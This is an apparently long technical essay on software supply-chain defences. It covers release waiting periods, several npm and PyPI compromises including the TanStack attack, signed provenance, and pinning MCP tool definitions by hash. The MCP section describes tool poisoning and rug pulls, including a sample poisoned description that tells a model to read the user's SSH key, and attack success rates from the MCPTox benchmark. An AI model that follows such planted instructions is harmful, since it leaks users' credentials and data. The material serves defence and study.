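A waiting period takes less work for the operator than a review. The operator waits for a while after a release is published before adopting it, in the hope that somebody else will find any problems. The update bot Renovate introduced such a setting in 2019 for a different reason: npm let publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours, which could break projects that had already adopted it. Dependabot added its version, called a cooldown, in July 2025 to defend against attacks.

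Tanaka and colleagues started from the 10,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub and removed copies, archived projects and those without a working and recently active Dependabot setup, which left 1,462. They read every change to each project's Dependabot settings from July 2025 to the end of April 2026. By then 135 projects, or 9.2 per cent, had adopted a cooldown, and none had given it up altogether.

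Two of the researchers read the discussion around each adoption and classified the motive. They could identify a motive in 92 cases, and security played a part in 83 of them. In 43 of the 75 cases where security was the only motive, maintainers were responding to a warning that they had set no waiting period. The warning came from a linter, a program that checks files for known mistakes. These maintainers may not have thought much about how long the waiting period should be.

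Most adopters kept their settings simple. A project can set a separate delay for each package ecosystem it uses, such as npm or pip, and the adopters had 251 such settings in force. Of these, 97.2 per cent gave a general delay, and 64.3 per cent of those general delays were seven days. Fewer than one in ten distinguished between major, minor and patch releases. Tanaka and colleagues say that seven days is the common choice but that they have no evidence it is the best. GitHub has since made three days the default for ordinary updates, with no delay for security updates.

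A setting can also look correct but have no effect. One project had written `default: 4` where Dependabot expects `default-days: 4`, so it had no delay.

### Three attacks by the clock

Microsoft's agent-framework is a toolkit for building AI agents. On 17 November 2026, an attacker published version 1.26.1 with code that stole credentials. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, quarantined it after 31 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. Two minutes later, the attacker, who still had publishing access, uploaded 1.26.2, which PyPI removed after about eight minutes.

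Tensorlake's npm package connects developers to a cloud service where AI agents run in isolation. A malicious version, 0.5.144, came out on 8 October 2026, and researchers detected it about 11 minutes later, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). The law firm doesn't say how long npm took to remove it. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) is dated the same day and describes the version as no longer available, so removal probably took less than a day.

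The third case lasted longest. On 17 February 2026, someone with a stolen npm token published version 2.3.0 of the command-line edition of Cline, an AI coding assistant. It installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' machines without asking. The Hacker News reports that the release stayed up from 3.26 to 11.30 a.m. Pacific time and was downloaded about 4,000 times. OpenClaw isn't malicious in itself, and a researcher at the security company Endor Labs rated the impact as low, but an attacker with the same access could have published something much worse.

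| Release | Time available | Would 1 hour have avoided it? | 1 day? | 3 or 7 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent-framework 1.26.1 | 31 minutes | yes | yes | yes |
| agent-framework 1.26.2 | about 8 minutes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tensorlake 0.5.144 | unknown; detection took about 11 minutes | unclear | very probably | yes |
| Cline 2.3.0 | about 8 hours | no | yes | yes |

These cases give no reason to prefer a seven-day wait over a one-day wait. But the table can include only attacks that someone has already found, and the case for a longer wait rests on those that take longer to find.

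Many projects that had no waiting period escaped by chance. A bot that checks for updates once a day, at a random time, had about a 2 per cent chance of finding agent-framework 1.26.1 while it was available, and about a 34 per cent chance of finding the Cline release. TechRadar estimates about 150 downloads of the malicious agent-framework releases, based on the package's average traffic. At that average rate, the first release alone would account for nearly all of them, and the second would add about 40.

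A Dependabot cooldown delays only the updates that Dependabot proposes. A developer who installs a package by hand, without a lock file, can still get a release that is five minutes old unless the installer has its own delay, which npm, pnpm and several others now offer. Waiting also works only if a version's contents stay the same during the wait. In the Trivy attack, the intruder moved existing tags to different commits, so a tool that checked only the age of the tag would have treated the changed versions as old. Git also accepts any date a committer supplies, so it is safest to count the wait from when the tool first detected the commit. These problems affect many users of the feature, since 116 of the 251 cooldown settings covered GitHub Actions.

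### The cost of waiting

For a waiting period of w days, the expected loss per update, from bad releases and from holes left unpatched, is roughly

C(w) = p·S(w)·H + q·h·w·L.

In the first term, p is the chance that a release is malicious, S(w) is the share of malicious releases still undetected after w days, and H is the harm from installing one. In the second, q is the chance that the update closes a security hole that matters to the operator, h is the daily chance that someone attacks through that hole, and L is the harm if they do. The second term is an approximation that holds while h·w is small. One more day of waiting is worthwhile as long as

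p·H·[S(w) − S(w+1)] > q·h·L.

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that one release in 10,000 is malicious, that one update in 100 closes a hole that matters, and that each such hole carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a breach per day. Treat every breach as equally bad, and suppose that 10 per cent of malicious releases remain undetected after one day, 5 per cent after three, 3 per cent after seven and 2 per cent after thirty. A million updates then lead to this many breaches:

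| Waiting period | From malicious releases | From staying unpatched | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 day | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 3 days | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 7 days | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 30 days | 2 | 30 | 32 |

The first day of waiting provides most of the benefit, and waiting periods from one day to a week give similar overall results. The best waiting period depends on estimates that no operator can make accurately, so GitHub's three days and the adopters' seven are both defensible, but a month is not defensible on these numbers.

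On the same figures, a reviewer who caught half of all malicious releases would cut the 100 breaches to 50 with no waiting period, and would have to catch nine in ten to match a one-day wait. After a seven-day wait, the same reviewer would prevent at most one or two more breaches in a million updates, and probably fewer, because specialists would already have missed the remaining malicious releases for a week. At ten minutes per update, reviewers would spend over 100,000 hours for each breach prevented. A firm would do better to have them review the few packages that can reach its most valuable credentials, and changes that can't be assessed by a rule, such as an unexpected request for a new permission.

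Many projects adopt updates much later than any waiting period would require, because nobody is updating them. Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, traced 1,677 cases in which a Java project adopted a release that fixed a known vulnerability. The median delay from release to adoption was 10.4 days with Dependabot's version updates switched on and 110.6 days without Dependabot. Projects that use a bot may simply be better run, so the whole difference can't be attributed to Dependabot. But even a seven-day waiting period would raise the median delay with Dependabot only to 17.4 days.

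Slow projects seem to be delayed mainly before human review begins. In the most common cases that Hasan and colleagues could link to a pull request or issue, developers opened it a median of 57.5 or 105 days after the vulnerability became public, depending on how the publisher had handled the fix. They adopted the fix a median of six days or less later. A firm could therefore keep human review and still get most of the speed of automatic merging by having a bot open the pull requests.

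### If everyone waits, who finds the malware?

A seven-day delay can still prevent infections when every operator adopts it, because most of the quick discoveries in 2026 came from specialists who scan new releases without waiting. If operators relied on each other to discover bad releases, the delay would only move every infection to the eighth day. Three security companies caught the agent-framework releases. Upwind, another security company, reports that its scanner flagged durabletask about 11 minutes after the first malicious upload. PyPI (2026) works with outside researchers who regularly scan packages and have a fast channel for reporting malware, though it also describes the 700 to 800 new projects it receives each day as a scaling challenge.

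The objection still partly holds for attacks that can be detected only on users' machines. Microsoft's threat researchers noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations on the day of the Cline attack, a signal that appears only after people install the release. If nearly everyone waits because of GitHub's default, such signals will come later. Large companies could supply some of them by installing new releases immediately on isolated machines with fake credentials and monitoring the results.

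After an alert, the registry still has to remove the malicious package. The durabletask attacker uploaded two more malicious versions after Upwind's scanner had flagged the attack. An operator who follows a waiting period therefore depends on researchers to detect malicious versions and on the registry to remove them in time.

### Payloads that lie dormant

An attacker who knows that most operators wait a week can write code that does nothing for eight days. Waiting then helps only if someone discovers the attack before the code activates. Scanners that inspect a package's files can find malware without it running, and the dormant period gives them more time to do so. The delay also increases the attacker's risk, because the publisher may notice the stolen account in the meantime.

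These replies work less well against a release that fetches its harmful part later. Cline 2.3.0 contained only an instruction to install the latest version of OpenClaw, so whoever controlled that package name decided what users got. The malware in Tensorlake could run code that its operators supplied remotely. Agent skills can also become malicious after people have installed them. Waiting periods also don't deal with a patient insider, who can easily wait another week. The backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, came in 2024 after a long campaign to win the maintainer's trust.

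A human reviewer has some chance of catching a dormant payload by reading the code, but almost none by reading only the release notes. Tensorlake's malicious files were in its public repository, under a maintainer's name, for about a day before the project's own release process published them, and evidently nobody reviewed them in time. The better defence against payloads that no one spots is to limit the damage. Paulsen recommends building software on machines that the firm deletes after each job, with credentials that expire within an hour and outgoing connections only to approved addresses.

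### Letting urgent fixes through

Some updates are too urgent for a waiting period. With the illustrative numbers above, if attackers are already using a security hole and each day carries a one-in-100 chance of a breach, delaying the fix by a day causes over a hundred times as much expected harm as it prevents. GitHub therefore exempts security updates from its default waiting period. Some projects in the cooldown study added their own exemptions, for instance for cryptographic libraries that need fast patches or for packages from their own organisation.

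Exempting security fixes from the waiting period only helps when somebody recognises a release as a security fix. Of the 832 vulnerabilities that Hasan and colleagues studied, 43 per cent were fixed with no public mention of the vulnerability alongside the fix. In about 82 per cent of the cases with full dates, the fixed release came out before the vulnerability appeared in the US government's public database. In such cases, an exemption that relies on published advisories can't apply on release day. This does less harm because fewer attackers know about the vulnerability at that stage, and the exemption can end the wait once the advisory appears.

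The exemption is worth having only if it is hard to claim, because attackers can pass off a malicious release as an urgent fix. In the illustrative table's seven-day case, if the exemption catches half of the real fixes in time, it prevents 3.5 of the seven breaches caused by staying unpatched. But malicious releases that qualify for the exemption also skip the wait, and the gain is lost once about one in 28 malicious releases qualifies.

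The publisher's own description of a release shouldn't be enough to exempt it from the waiting period. A rule can require an advisory from a body the publisher doesn't control, naming the vulnerable versions and the version that fixes them, and exempt only that fixed version. An attacker would then have to deceive the advisory's reviewers as well as steal a publishing account. The firm can also have a person approve each exemption. This is practical because there will be few of them, and a reviewer with one urgent update has more time for it than a reviewer with ten routine updates has for each.

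The agent-framework attack shows why urgent updates need such a check. Two minutes after PyPI quarantined 1.26.1, version 1.26.2 was available under Microsoft's name, and an operator hurrying to replace the bad release could easily have mistaken it for the fix. The security company StepSecurity advised users to go back to 1.26.0 instead. In an emergency, an older version that the firm has already used can be safer than a fix that has just appeared.

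## The TanStack attack: malicious releases with valid proof of origin

Someone used a stolen publishing token to release the malicious version of Cline. An operator can try to block such releases with a rule like "adopt a new version if the trusted publisher's build system signed it". On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building websites. All of them would have satisfied that rule.

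### Who signs what

A signer uses a private key to create a digital signature from a file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed those exact bytes, but the verifier still needs some reason to think the key belongs to the publisher.

For an npm package, that reason can come from the job that builds it. A GitHub workflow is a file in the project's repository that lists a job's steps, such as testing, building and publishing. While the job runs, GitHub can give it an identity token, a signed statement of which repository and workflow it belongs to. The job can use this token to publish the package and to sign provenance for it.

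Publishing this way is called *trusted publishing*. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) introduced it as a replacement for stored passwords and tokens. A maintainer tells npm once which workflow may publish a package. When a job from that workflow presents its identity token, npm checks the token against this setting and issues a publishing token. The publishing token works for a single package and lasts only minutes, according to *Stop rotating npm tokens*, a guide from Optimism, a blockchain project that switched to trusted publishing.

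To sign provenance, the job sends its identity token to Sigstore, a public signing service. According to npm's *Generating provenance statements*, Sigstore checks the token, issues a short-lived certificate and records the signature in a public log. The npm registry separately signs a record of the publication.

| Signed record | Who signs it | What a verifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Identity token | GitHub | The job belongs to this repository and workflow |
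| Certificate | Sigstore | The temporary signing key belongs to that job |
| Provenance | The job, with the temporary key | The package came from this repository, workflow and build service |
| Publication record | npm's registry | Someone with permission to publish the package did so |

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an open standard that grades how far a verifier can rely on provenance. Build Level 1 requires only that provenance exists. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and authenticated provenance. Level 3 adds isolation, so that one build can't influence another and a build's steps can't reach the key that signs its provenance. According to *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), SLSA's own analysis of the TanStack attack, a verifier trusts every developer who can influence the build at Level 2, but trusts the build service instead at Level 3.

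### Two batches, six minutes apart

The attacker ran their own code inside TanStack's release job, where it could use the job's identity. The rest of this account comes mainly from TanStack's *Postmortem*, published the same day.

A maintainer merged two ordinary fixes shortly after 19.15 UTC, and each merge started the release workflow. The tests failed both times, so GitHub skipped the step that normally publishes the packages. But the attacker's code obtained publishing tokens in the job's name and uploaded packages straight to npm, one batch at about 19.20 and another at 19.26. It published two malicious versions of each of 42 packages.

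Anyone who installed one of the malicious releases ran the malware, which looked for cloud, GitHub and other credentials. It then searched for packages the victim could publish and added itself to them, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026).

TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the malicious ones from outside researchers. It says this took about 20 minutes, although its timeline puts the public report at roughly 19.50, half an hour after the first batch. Removing the packages took longer because npm doesn't let publishers withdraw a version that other packages depend on. TanStack could only mark most of the versions as deprecated and ask npm's staff to take them down, which it says added hours during which people could still install them.

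By then the malware had spread to other publishers. The Hacker News lists affected packages from Mistral AI, the automation company UiPath, the search project OpenSearch and Guardrails AI, whose library checks the inputs and outputs of language models. The Guardrails AI version ran its malicious code as soon as a program loaded the library. On infected machines the malware also attached itself to Claude Code, so that it would run again whenever the developer opened the assistant. Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* counts 373 malicious versions of 169 packages for that day, and other researchers give similar totals.

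### Why the releases passed

Suppose an operator had written the signature rule carefully, as a list of conditions, and a bot had checked the first malicious version of TanStack's `history` package against it:

| Condition | Malicious release |
|---|---|
| The package matches the signed hash | met |
| Sigstore issued the certificate | met |
| The repository is TanStack/router | met |
| The workflow is `release.yml` on the main branch | met |
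| A GitHub-hosted machine ran the build | met |

The attacker had forged none of this, as the packages did come out of a job that GitHub ran for TanStack's release workflow, and the provenance recorded that accurately. But provenance doesn't record whether the maintainers meant to release a package or whether its contents are safe. StepSecurity, one of the companies that detected the attack, similarly told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, that provenance confirms which pipeline produced an artefact. The operator's intended set held releases that TanStack had decided to make, while the admitted set held whatever came out of TanStack's release job, a difference that had probably never mattered before 11 May.

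Trusted publishing is also a standing approval. TanStack had configured npm once to accept whatever its release workflow published, and it complained in its postmortem that no one reviews each publication after that. An operator with the signature rule therefore relied on both its own standing approval and TanStack's. A person had merged the two fixes, but no one at TanStack or at the operator had approved the 84 releases.

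If TanStack's account is right, a tighter setting at npm would not have stopped the malicious releases. A researcher at Endor Labs, quoted in The Hacker News, says TanStack had trusted its whole repository when it could have limited that trust to one workflow on one protected branch. That limit is sensible, but TanStack and SLSA both trace the releases to the expected workflow on the main branch.

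### Was it really Level 3?

Reports of the attack often say that the packages had valid Level 3 provenance. This description comes from Kurmi (2026), the StepSecurity researcher who first wrote about the releases. If correct, it would count against SLSA, since Level 3 is supposed to prevent this kind of interference.

The SLSA project replies that the signatures were valid but the level of provenance was too low, since npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. The attacker used one build to influence a later one and took a credential from inside the job, and Level 3 requires a build service to prevent both. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but its published requirements support it here. The difference is easy to miss because a valid signature looks the same at either level, so a verifier has to find out separately what the named build service guarantees.

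An operator that required Level 3 would have refused the malicious releases, but also every genuine TanStack release that had only npm's built-in provenance. On GitHub, a project can currently reach Level 3 by building through a shared workflow that its own developers don't control, but the operator must then trust whoever maintains that workflow. Level 3 also doesn't protect against malicious source code, which even a perfectly isolated service would build.

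### What it cost OpenAI

OpenAI was among the firms that installed an infected package. Its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), dated two days after the attack, reports that the malware affected two employees' devices. The attacker used them to reach some of OpenAI's internal code repositories and take a limited number of credentials. The company found no evidence that the attacker had accessed user data or altered its software.

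However, those repositories held the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps, including ChatGPT for the Mac. OpenAI replaced the certificates and gave Mac users until 12 June 2026 to update, after which macOS would block new downloads and launches of apps signed with the old certificate. OpenAI had seen no malware signed in its name, but a thief with the certificate could have given a fake ChatGPT app a signature as genuine as those on the TanStack packages. OpenAI therefore worked with platform providers to stop new apps from passing Apple's checks under the old certificate.

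OpenAI had already begun to impose a waiting period on new packages and to roll out software that checks their provenance. The two devices didn't yet have the new settings, which the company says would have prevented the download. It doesn't say which setting, but it must have been mainly the waiting period, since the provenance was valid.

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, also suffered a ransom incident. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says the attacker got into the company's GitHub environment but not into customers' production systems.

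### The case for checking provenance anyway

Requiring provenance still keeps out releases that bypass the publisher's pipeline. Someone with a stolen npm token can publish from any computer, but can't produce provenance that names the project's workflow. An impostor who registers a package under a confusingly similar name can't produce it either. If Cline had been publishing with provenance, an operator that required it would have refused the malicious version.

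The requirement might have stopped part of the spread from TanStack. The malware looked for stored npm tokens that could publish without a second login step, and Mistral AI said its case involved an affected developer's device. If the attacker published Mistral's packages from outside Mistral's build system, the packages would have failed a rule requiring provenance from that system.

Long-lived tokens are also more dangerous if stolen. npm's *Trusted publishers* notes that they can leak into job logs and that a thief can use them until someone revokes them. It also says that trusted publishing's credentials "cannot be extracted", which the TanStack attack disproved. But these credentials expire quickly, so once TanStack had removed the attacker's code from its pipeline, it had no stolen npm token to find and revoke.

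However, moving to trusted publishing can leave no person involved in a release. A maintainer who publishes from their own computer with two-factor authentication (a second login step, such as a security key) is at least present for every release, but a pipeline can publish by itself.

Defenders of provenance also point out that it speeds up tracing, because it leads investigators to a particular repository and workflow. TanStack identified the entry point by 21.30, about an hour and a half after its response began, but its own job logs may have been enough for that. The public provenance record was probably more useful to outsiders, who did not have those logs.

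### What would have refused these releases?

One possibility is for a person at the publisher to approve each release. On 22 May, eleven days after the attack, GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) announced the general availability of such a step. The build job uploads a package to a queue, and npm releases it only after a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. A publisher can restrict its workflow to the queue. With that setting, TanStack's attacker could only have added 84 unexpected packages to the queue, where they would have needed a maintainer's approval. The maintainer of nuqs, another JavaScript library, writes in *Staged publishing for supply-chain security* that he values the approval step because an approval request for a release he hadn't started would warn him of an attack.

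The approver would be less likely to notice malware inside a release that they were expecting. npm's *Staged publishing* shows them the package's name, version, publisher and hash, all of which could look normal, and they would have to download the package to see what had changed. They can also approve up to 100 packages with one confirmation, so they could have released all 84 TanStack versions with two. npm doesn't require a second person to approve a release. According to GitHub, any maintainer with permission to publish can do so. GitHub has since added a malware scan that must finish before approval (*Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026), which should help with malware that scanners recognise.

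TanStack also plans to have designated owners review changes to its workflow files, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. This review would protect the file that determines what TanStack's standing approval lets through, but the attacker hadn't edited that file.

Requiring a matching independent rebuild would have blocked the releases without relying on anyone's attention. In such a rebuild, someone outside TanStack builds the same source code on separate machines and compares the result with the published package. The rebuilt packages wouldn't have contained the malware, because it entered during TanStack's own build. The comparison works best when the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same bytes. Otherwise, harmless differences can hide a malicious one. A rebuild also reproduces any malware already in the source, such as the malware in Tensorlake's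 repository.

Comparing the package with the source takes less work and would also have exposed the attack. Each malicious package contained a large file, `router_init.js`, that TanStack's source didn't have. The package's manifest also listed an extra dependency, at a commit under the name `tanstack/router`. That reference looked official and pinned exact content, but the commit was in a stranger's copy of the project. GitHub serves commits from every copy under the original's name, so a check must confirm that the commit is on a branch TanStack controls.

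A separate condition, requiring evidence that people reviewed the source, would have let these releases in. SLSA's newer Source Track records whether a project enforced its review rules and who took part, which helps against an attacker who slips bad code into the repository. The TanStack malware was never in the reviewed source, so even a perfect record of reviews would not have revealed it.

SLSA suggests watching for packages that appear during failed jobs, as both batches did. An operator couldn't have used this check at the moment of publication, because npm received the two batches eight and six seconds before their jobs ended, but a bot that waited a minute could have. TanStack regards the failure as luck. The malware happened to break the tests, and a more careful attacker could have let the job succeed.

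An operator can compare packages with their source without the publisher's help, but refusing every mismatch would block many ordinary updates, which also contain files that aren't in the source. The operator could instead adopt matching updates automatically after the usual waiting period and have a person review the rest. The reviewer would start with a short list of unexplained files, which in the TanStack attack would have included a 2.3-megabyte file of scrambled code.

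## Approved agent tools whose definitions change later

An operator who doubts a TanStack package can keep a copy, hash it and compare it with its source. The operator has much less to examine with a remote tool server, which sends the assistant a list of tools on request and may send a different list the next day.

### What a tool server sends

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the client, which is the part of the assistant that talks to a tool server, sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a definition of each tool. According to the MCP specification's *Tools* page, dated 28 July 2026, a definition contains a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts and their types. It may also contain a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations about the tool's behaviour.

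The client passes the tools' descriptions and schemas to the model, which uses them to decide which tool to call and what arguments to give it. Descriptions therefore work as instructions, and the model is supposed to follow useful ones such as "Search by email address, because names are not unique." An attacker can put harmful instructions in the same place, a technique called tool poisoning. If the harmful change comes after the user has approved the tool, it is called a rug pull.

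In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often models follow poisoned tool descriptions. They took 353 tools from 45 real servers and wrote 1,348 test cases (though their breakdown by type adds up to 1,497). Each case paired an ordinary user request with an extra tool whose description contained a malicious instruction. One description told the model to read the user's private SSH key, a login credential, before any file operation, as a "security check". An attack succeeded if the model used one of the server's legitimate tools to carry out the instruction, so the model never had to call the poisoned tool.

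Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5 per cent of the time on average. They succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than any other model, but in fewer than 3 per cent of cases. Attacks that altered an argument, such as the recipient of an email, worked best, at 46.7 per cent. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates can't be assumed to apply to current ones. The test recorded only the calls that the models made, with no user present to refuse them.

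### What the user has approved

If a client stores only the name of an approved tool, the user has approved whatever definition the server later returns under that name. The specification recommends that servers which support change notices send one to subscribed clients when their tool list changes, but an attacker has no reason to send it. The specification's tools page does not include a version number or hash for a definition, and it does not require clients to ask for approval again when a definition changes. It does recommend that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but the user may see only a request to read a file, without the new sentence in the tool's definition that caused it.

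A proposal called SEP-1766 would make servers publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design record from a project that already does something similar, lists the proposal as still open on 1 May. SEP-1766 doesn't appear in the index of accepted and final proposals, Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*, or among the July changes in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Published hashes would make honest changes easier to notice. But an attacker who controls the server would publish the correct hash for the new definition, so the client would still have to keep the old hash and compare the two.

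Clients can do more than the specification calls for. *MCP-38* (March 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, states that current clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. Developers update clients often, so this may be out of date. An operator can test its own client by changing a tool's description on a test server and seeing whether the client asks for approval again.

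Cursor, an AI code editor, had a related flaw, recorded as CVE-2025-54136. A project's configuration file names each tool server and gives the command that starts it. In versions up to 1.2.4, once a user had approved an entry, anyone who could edit the file in a shared repository could replace the command, and Cursor would run the new one without asking. The security company Check Point demonstrated this in 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3 by asking for approval again when an entry changes. The new prompt covers the command that starts the server, but Cursor may not check the tool definitions the server sends once it is running.

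### Pinning a definition by its hash

A client can tie approval to the exact content of a tool's definition instead of the tool's name. Suppose the firm's database server offers a tool called `find_customer` that takes an email address as its only argument.

The client first has to put the definition into a canonical form, because the same data can be written with its fields in a different order or with different spacing, and each variant would have a different hash. mcp-warden's *What is an MCP rug pull?*, which documents a small open-source pinning tool, uses a published standard, RFC 8785, that sorts the field names and removes optional spaces. The definition then becomes a single line:

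`{"description":"Find a customer by email address.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"email":{"type":"string"}},"required":["email"],"type":"object"},"name":"find_customer"}`

After a person reads and approves the definition, the client stores its hash, H₁, and the full text so that it can later show what has changed. Whenever the client fetches the list again, it recalculates the hash and compares it with H₁ before passing the definition to the model. Older advice was to compare at each connection, but the July revision removed sessions and the opening handshake. Each list now has a period during which the client may reuse it, five minutes in the specification's example, so the client should compare hashes at every fetch.

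In March the supplier adds the sentence "Matching ignores capital letters." In May it adds a required argument called `context`, described as "The user's recent messages, to improve matching."

| Definition received | Hash | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| As approved | H₁ | The model may use the tool |
| With the sentence about capital letters | H₂ | The client blocks the tool; a person approves the change, and H₂ replaces H₁ |
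| With the required `context` argument | H₃ | The client blocks the tool; a person refuses the change, and H₂ stays |

The hash shows only that something changed, so the person has to notice that the second change would send the user's messages to the supplier with every search. A warning alone would not be enough, because the model could act on the new definition while the warning was still on the screen.

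The hash also has to cover every field. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal test project, jkelly-dev1 found that hashing only what the approval dialog showed caught one of eight changes. By its own description, mcpseal, another pinning tool, hashes the name, description and input schema, which would leave out titles, annotations and output schemas. Each tool needs its own hash because the specification only recommends that servers keep the list in a constant order. The list may also depend on the client's login credentials, so an automated check running under its own account may get different tools from the ones users get.

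*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes adding signatures and version numbers to tool definitions. The supplier signs each definition, including its version and the permissions it needs, and the client checks the signature. The client asks the user for approval again when a new version arrives or when the content changes under an old version number. A signature stops an impostor from copying a well-known tool's name and description, which a plain hash can't do at the first approval. It does little against a dishonest supplier or a thief with the supplier's key, since either can sign a bad new version and ask the user to accept it. The proposal includes pseudo-code and demonstration software but no measurements, so it provides no evidence of how users would answer the prompts.

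### Changes that could pass without a person

A firm whose tools stop working after every harmless edit will want a rule that accepts some changes automatically and sends the others to a person. mcp-warden sorts changes by kind and severity, but it still fails the build after any change.

Input schemas look like the easiest place to start, because software can compare them. A rule could accept a new schema if the old one already allowed every call that the new one allows:

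V_new ⊆ V_old,

where V is the set of valid calls. A change that lowers the maximum number of results from 100 to 50 passes this test. Unfortunately, so does the `context` argument. By default, JSON schemas allow arguments they don't mention, so the old schema already permitted a call with an email address and an unlisted `context`. The new one just makes it compulsory. Formally the change is a restriction, but in practice the model starts sending the user's messages. The rule would therefore also have to reject new argument names.

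A rule for adopting changed definitions automatically would also have to reject changed defaults. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compared two versions of GitHub's tool server. If a call to create a repository gives only a name, version 1.3 creates a public repository and version 1.4 creates a private one.

Descriptions are harder, because no program can reliably tell a harmless sentence from a harmful one. Wang and colleagues recommend that an attacker's description contain a trigger, an action and a plausible reason. Honest guidance often has the same three parts, as in "Before searching, convert the address to lower case, because matching is case-sensitive." When Wang and colleagues put attack texts from another benchmark into tool descriptions, almost none worked, which they attribute to the missing trigger. The attacks that succeeded therefore read like ordinary guidance.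 An automatic filter is worth running because it can catch crude cases, but a sentence that passes it may still be harmful. Deleting text isn't safe either, since it may remove a warning not to send customer data outside the company.

*MCP-38* also describes gradual drift, where small changes that each look harmless add up to a malicious tool. The FDA's solution to the same problem in medical devices also works here. Reviewers would see how each new definition differs from the originally approved one as well as from the previous one.

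The level of caution applied to a changed tool definition has to depend on everything the assistant can reach, not just on the importance of that tool. In the MCPTox attacks, the poisoned description acted through other tools. A reworded weather tool can lead the model to misuse a file reader in the same assistant, so it isn't safe to let weather tools change freely and restrict only payment tools.

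A firm can still automatically accept the removal of a tool, or tighter limits on existing arguments if no text, argument name or default has changed, but little else. It can also reduce interruptions by giving the model the approved description while the new one waits for review. That would work for the sentence about capital letters, but it fails when the server's behaviour has also changed. An assistant still using version 1.4's definition after GitHub's server went back to version 1.3 could leave out the privacy setting, relying on a private default, and create a public repository.

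Tools that the server adds later need their own rule, because there is no stored hash to compare them against. The safest default is to hide a new tool's definition from the model until a person approves it. Blocking calls to the tool is not enough, since a poisoned description can manipulate the model even if the tool is never called.

### How many prompts would there be?

Ordinary updates will cause most hash mismatches. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* gives the example of a developer who updates a server from version 1.4.2 to 1.5.0. The maintainer has reworded three descriptions, so the update triggers three alerts that can't be distinguished from an attack by hash alone. Grouping the alerts by release would let a reviewer handle them in one decision.

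*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents cope with changing servers, found that 32.5 per cent of the original tools had changed by the latest server versions and suppliers had withdrawn another 22.1 per cent. At that rate, a firm with 200 tools would eventually have to review changes to about 65 of them.

A few servers may account for most changes to tool definitions. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official MCP registry, a public catalogue of servers, for 89 days. About 12 per cent of entries changed within 30 days. Among servers with enough observations, three-quarters never changed, while the 5 per cent that changed most often accounted for 61 per cent of all changes. These figures are only a rough guide because they cover catalogue entries, not the tool definitions that servers send. If definitions change as unevenly, a firm could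 avoid most re-approval prompts by replacing a handful of servers.

Published figures on how people answer agents' prompts concern actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and don't measure how carefully people re-approve a changed tool. Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those actions probably deserved approval, but a user who almost always clicks yes has little reason to read closely. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a review of 290 public misuse reports, which found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to files and constantly approving its work.

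If a re-approval prompt looks like the routine ones, users will probably approve it just as quickly. The prompt should show the old and new wording side by side. It is also better sent to an administrator than to a developer who is waiting for the assistant to finish a task.

### Changes behind an unchanged definition

Most published rug pulls are demonstrations, and they are easy to produce. In *MCP rug-pull attack worries mount* (Mello, 2026), Collin Abidi of Carnegie Mellon University said it took him about ten minutes to get most of the way to publishing a tool that could manipulate an agent.

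A definition hash would probably have missed a real attack carried out through the npm package postmark-mcp. The package let assistants send email through the email company Postmark, which had not published it. Fifteen versions behaved normally. In September 2025, version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the publisher's address, according to Koi Security, the company that reported it. Koi estimated from download counts that about 300 organisations were affected.

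Adding that line required no change to the tool's name, description or arguments. But postmark-mcp ran from a downloaded package, so a lock file would have kept the firm on an earlier version, and a reviewer comparing the two versions could have seen the new line.

With a remote server there is no package to pin. A tool's behaviour can change while its definition stays the same, even without an attacker. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* found this for two ordinary releases of a reference server for Git. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the signed definition also include a hash of the API contract, the formal description of the interface behind the tool. The hash would reveal a changed interface, but not different code behind the same interface. In their example, a wallpaper tool starts searching the user's documents for financial data and uploading them. It could do this without any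 change to its definition or contract.

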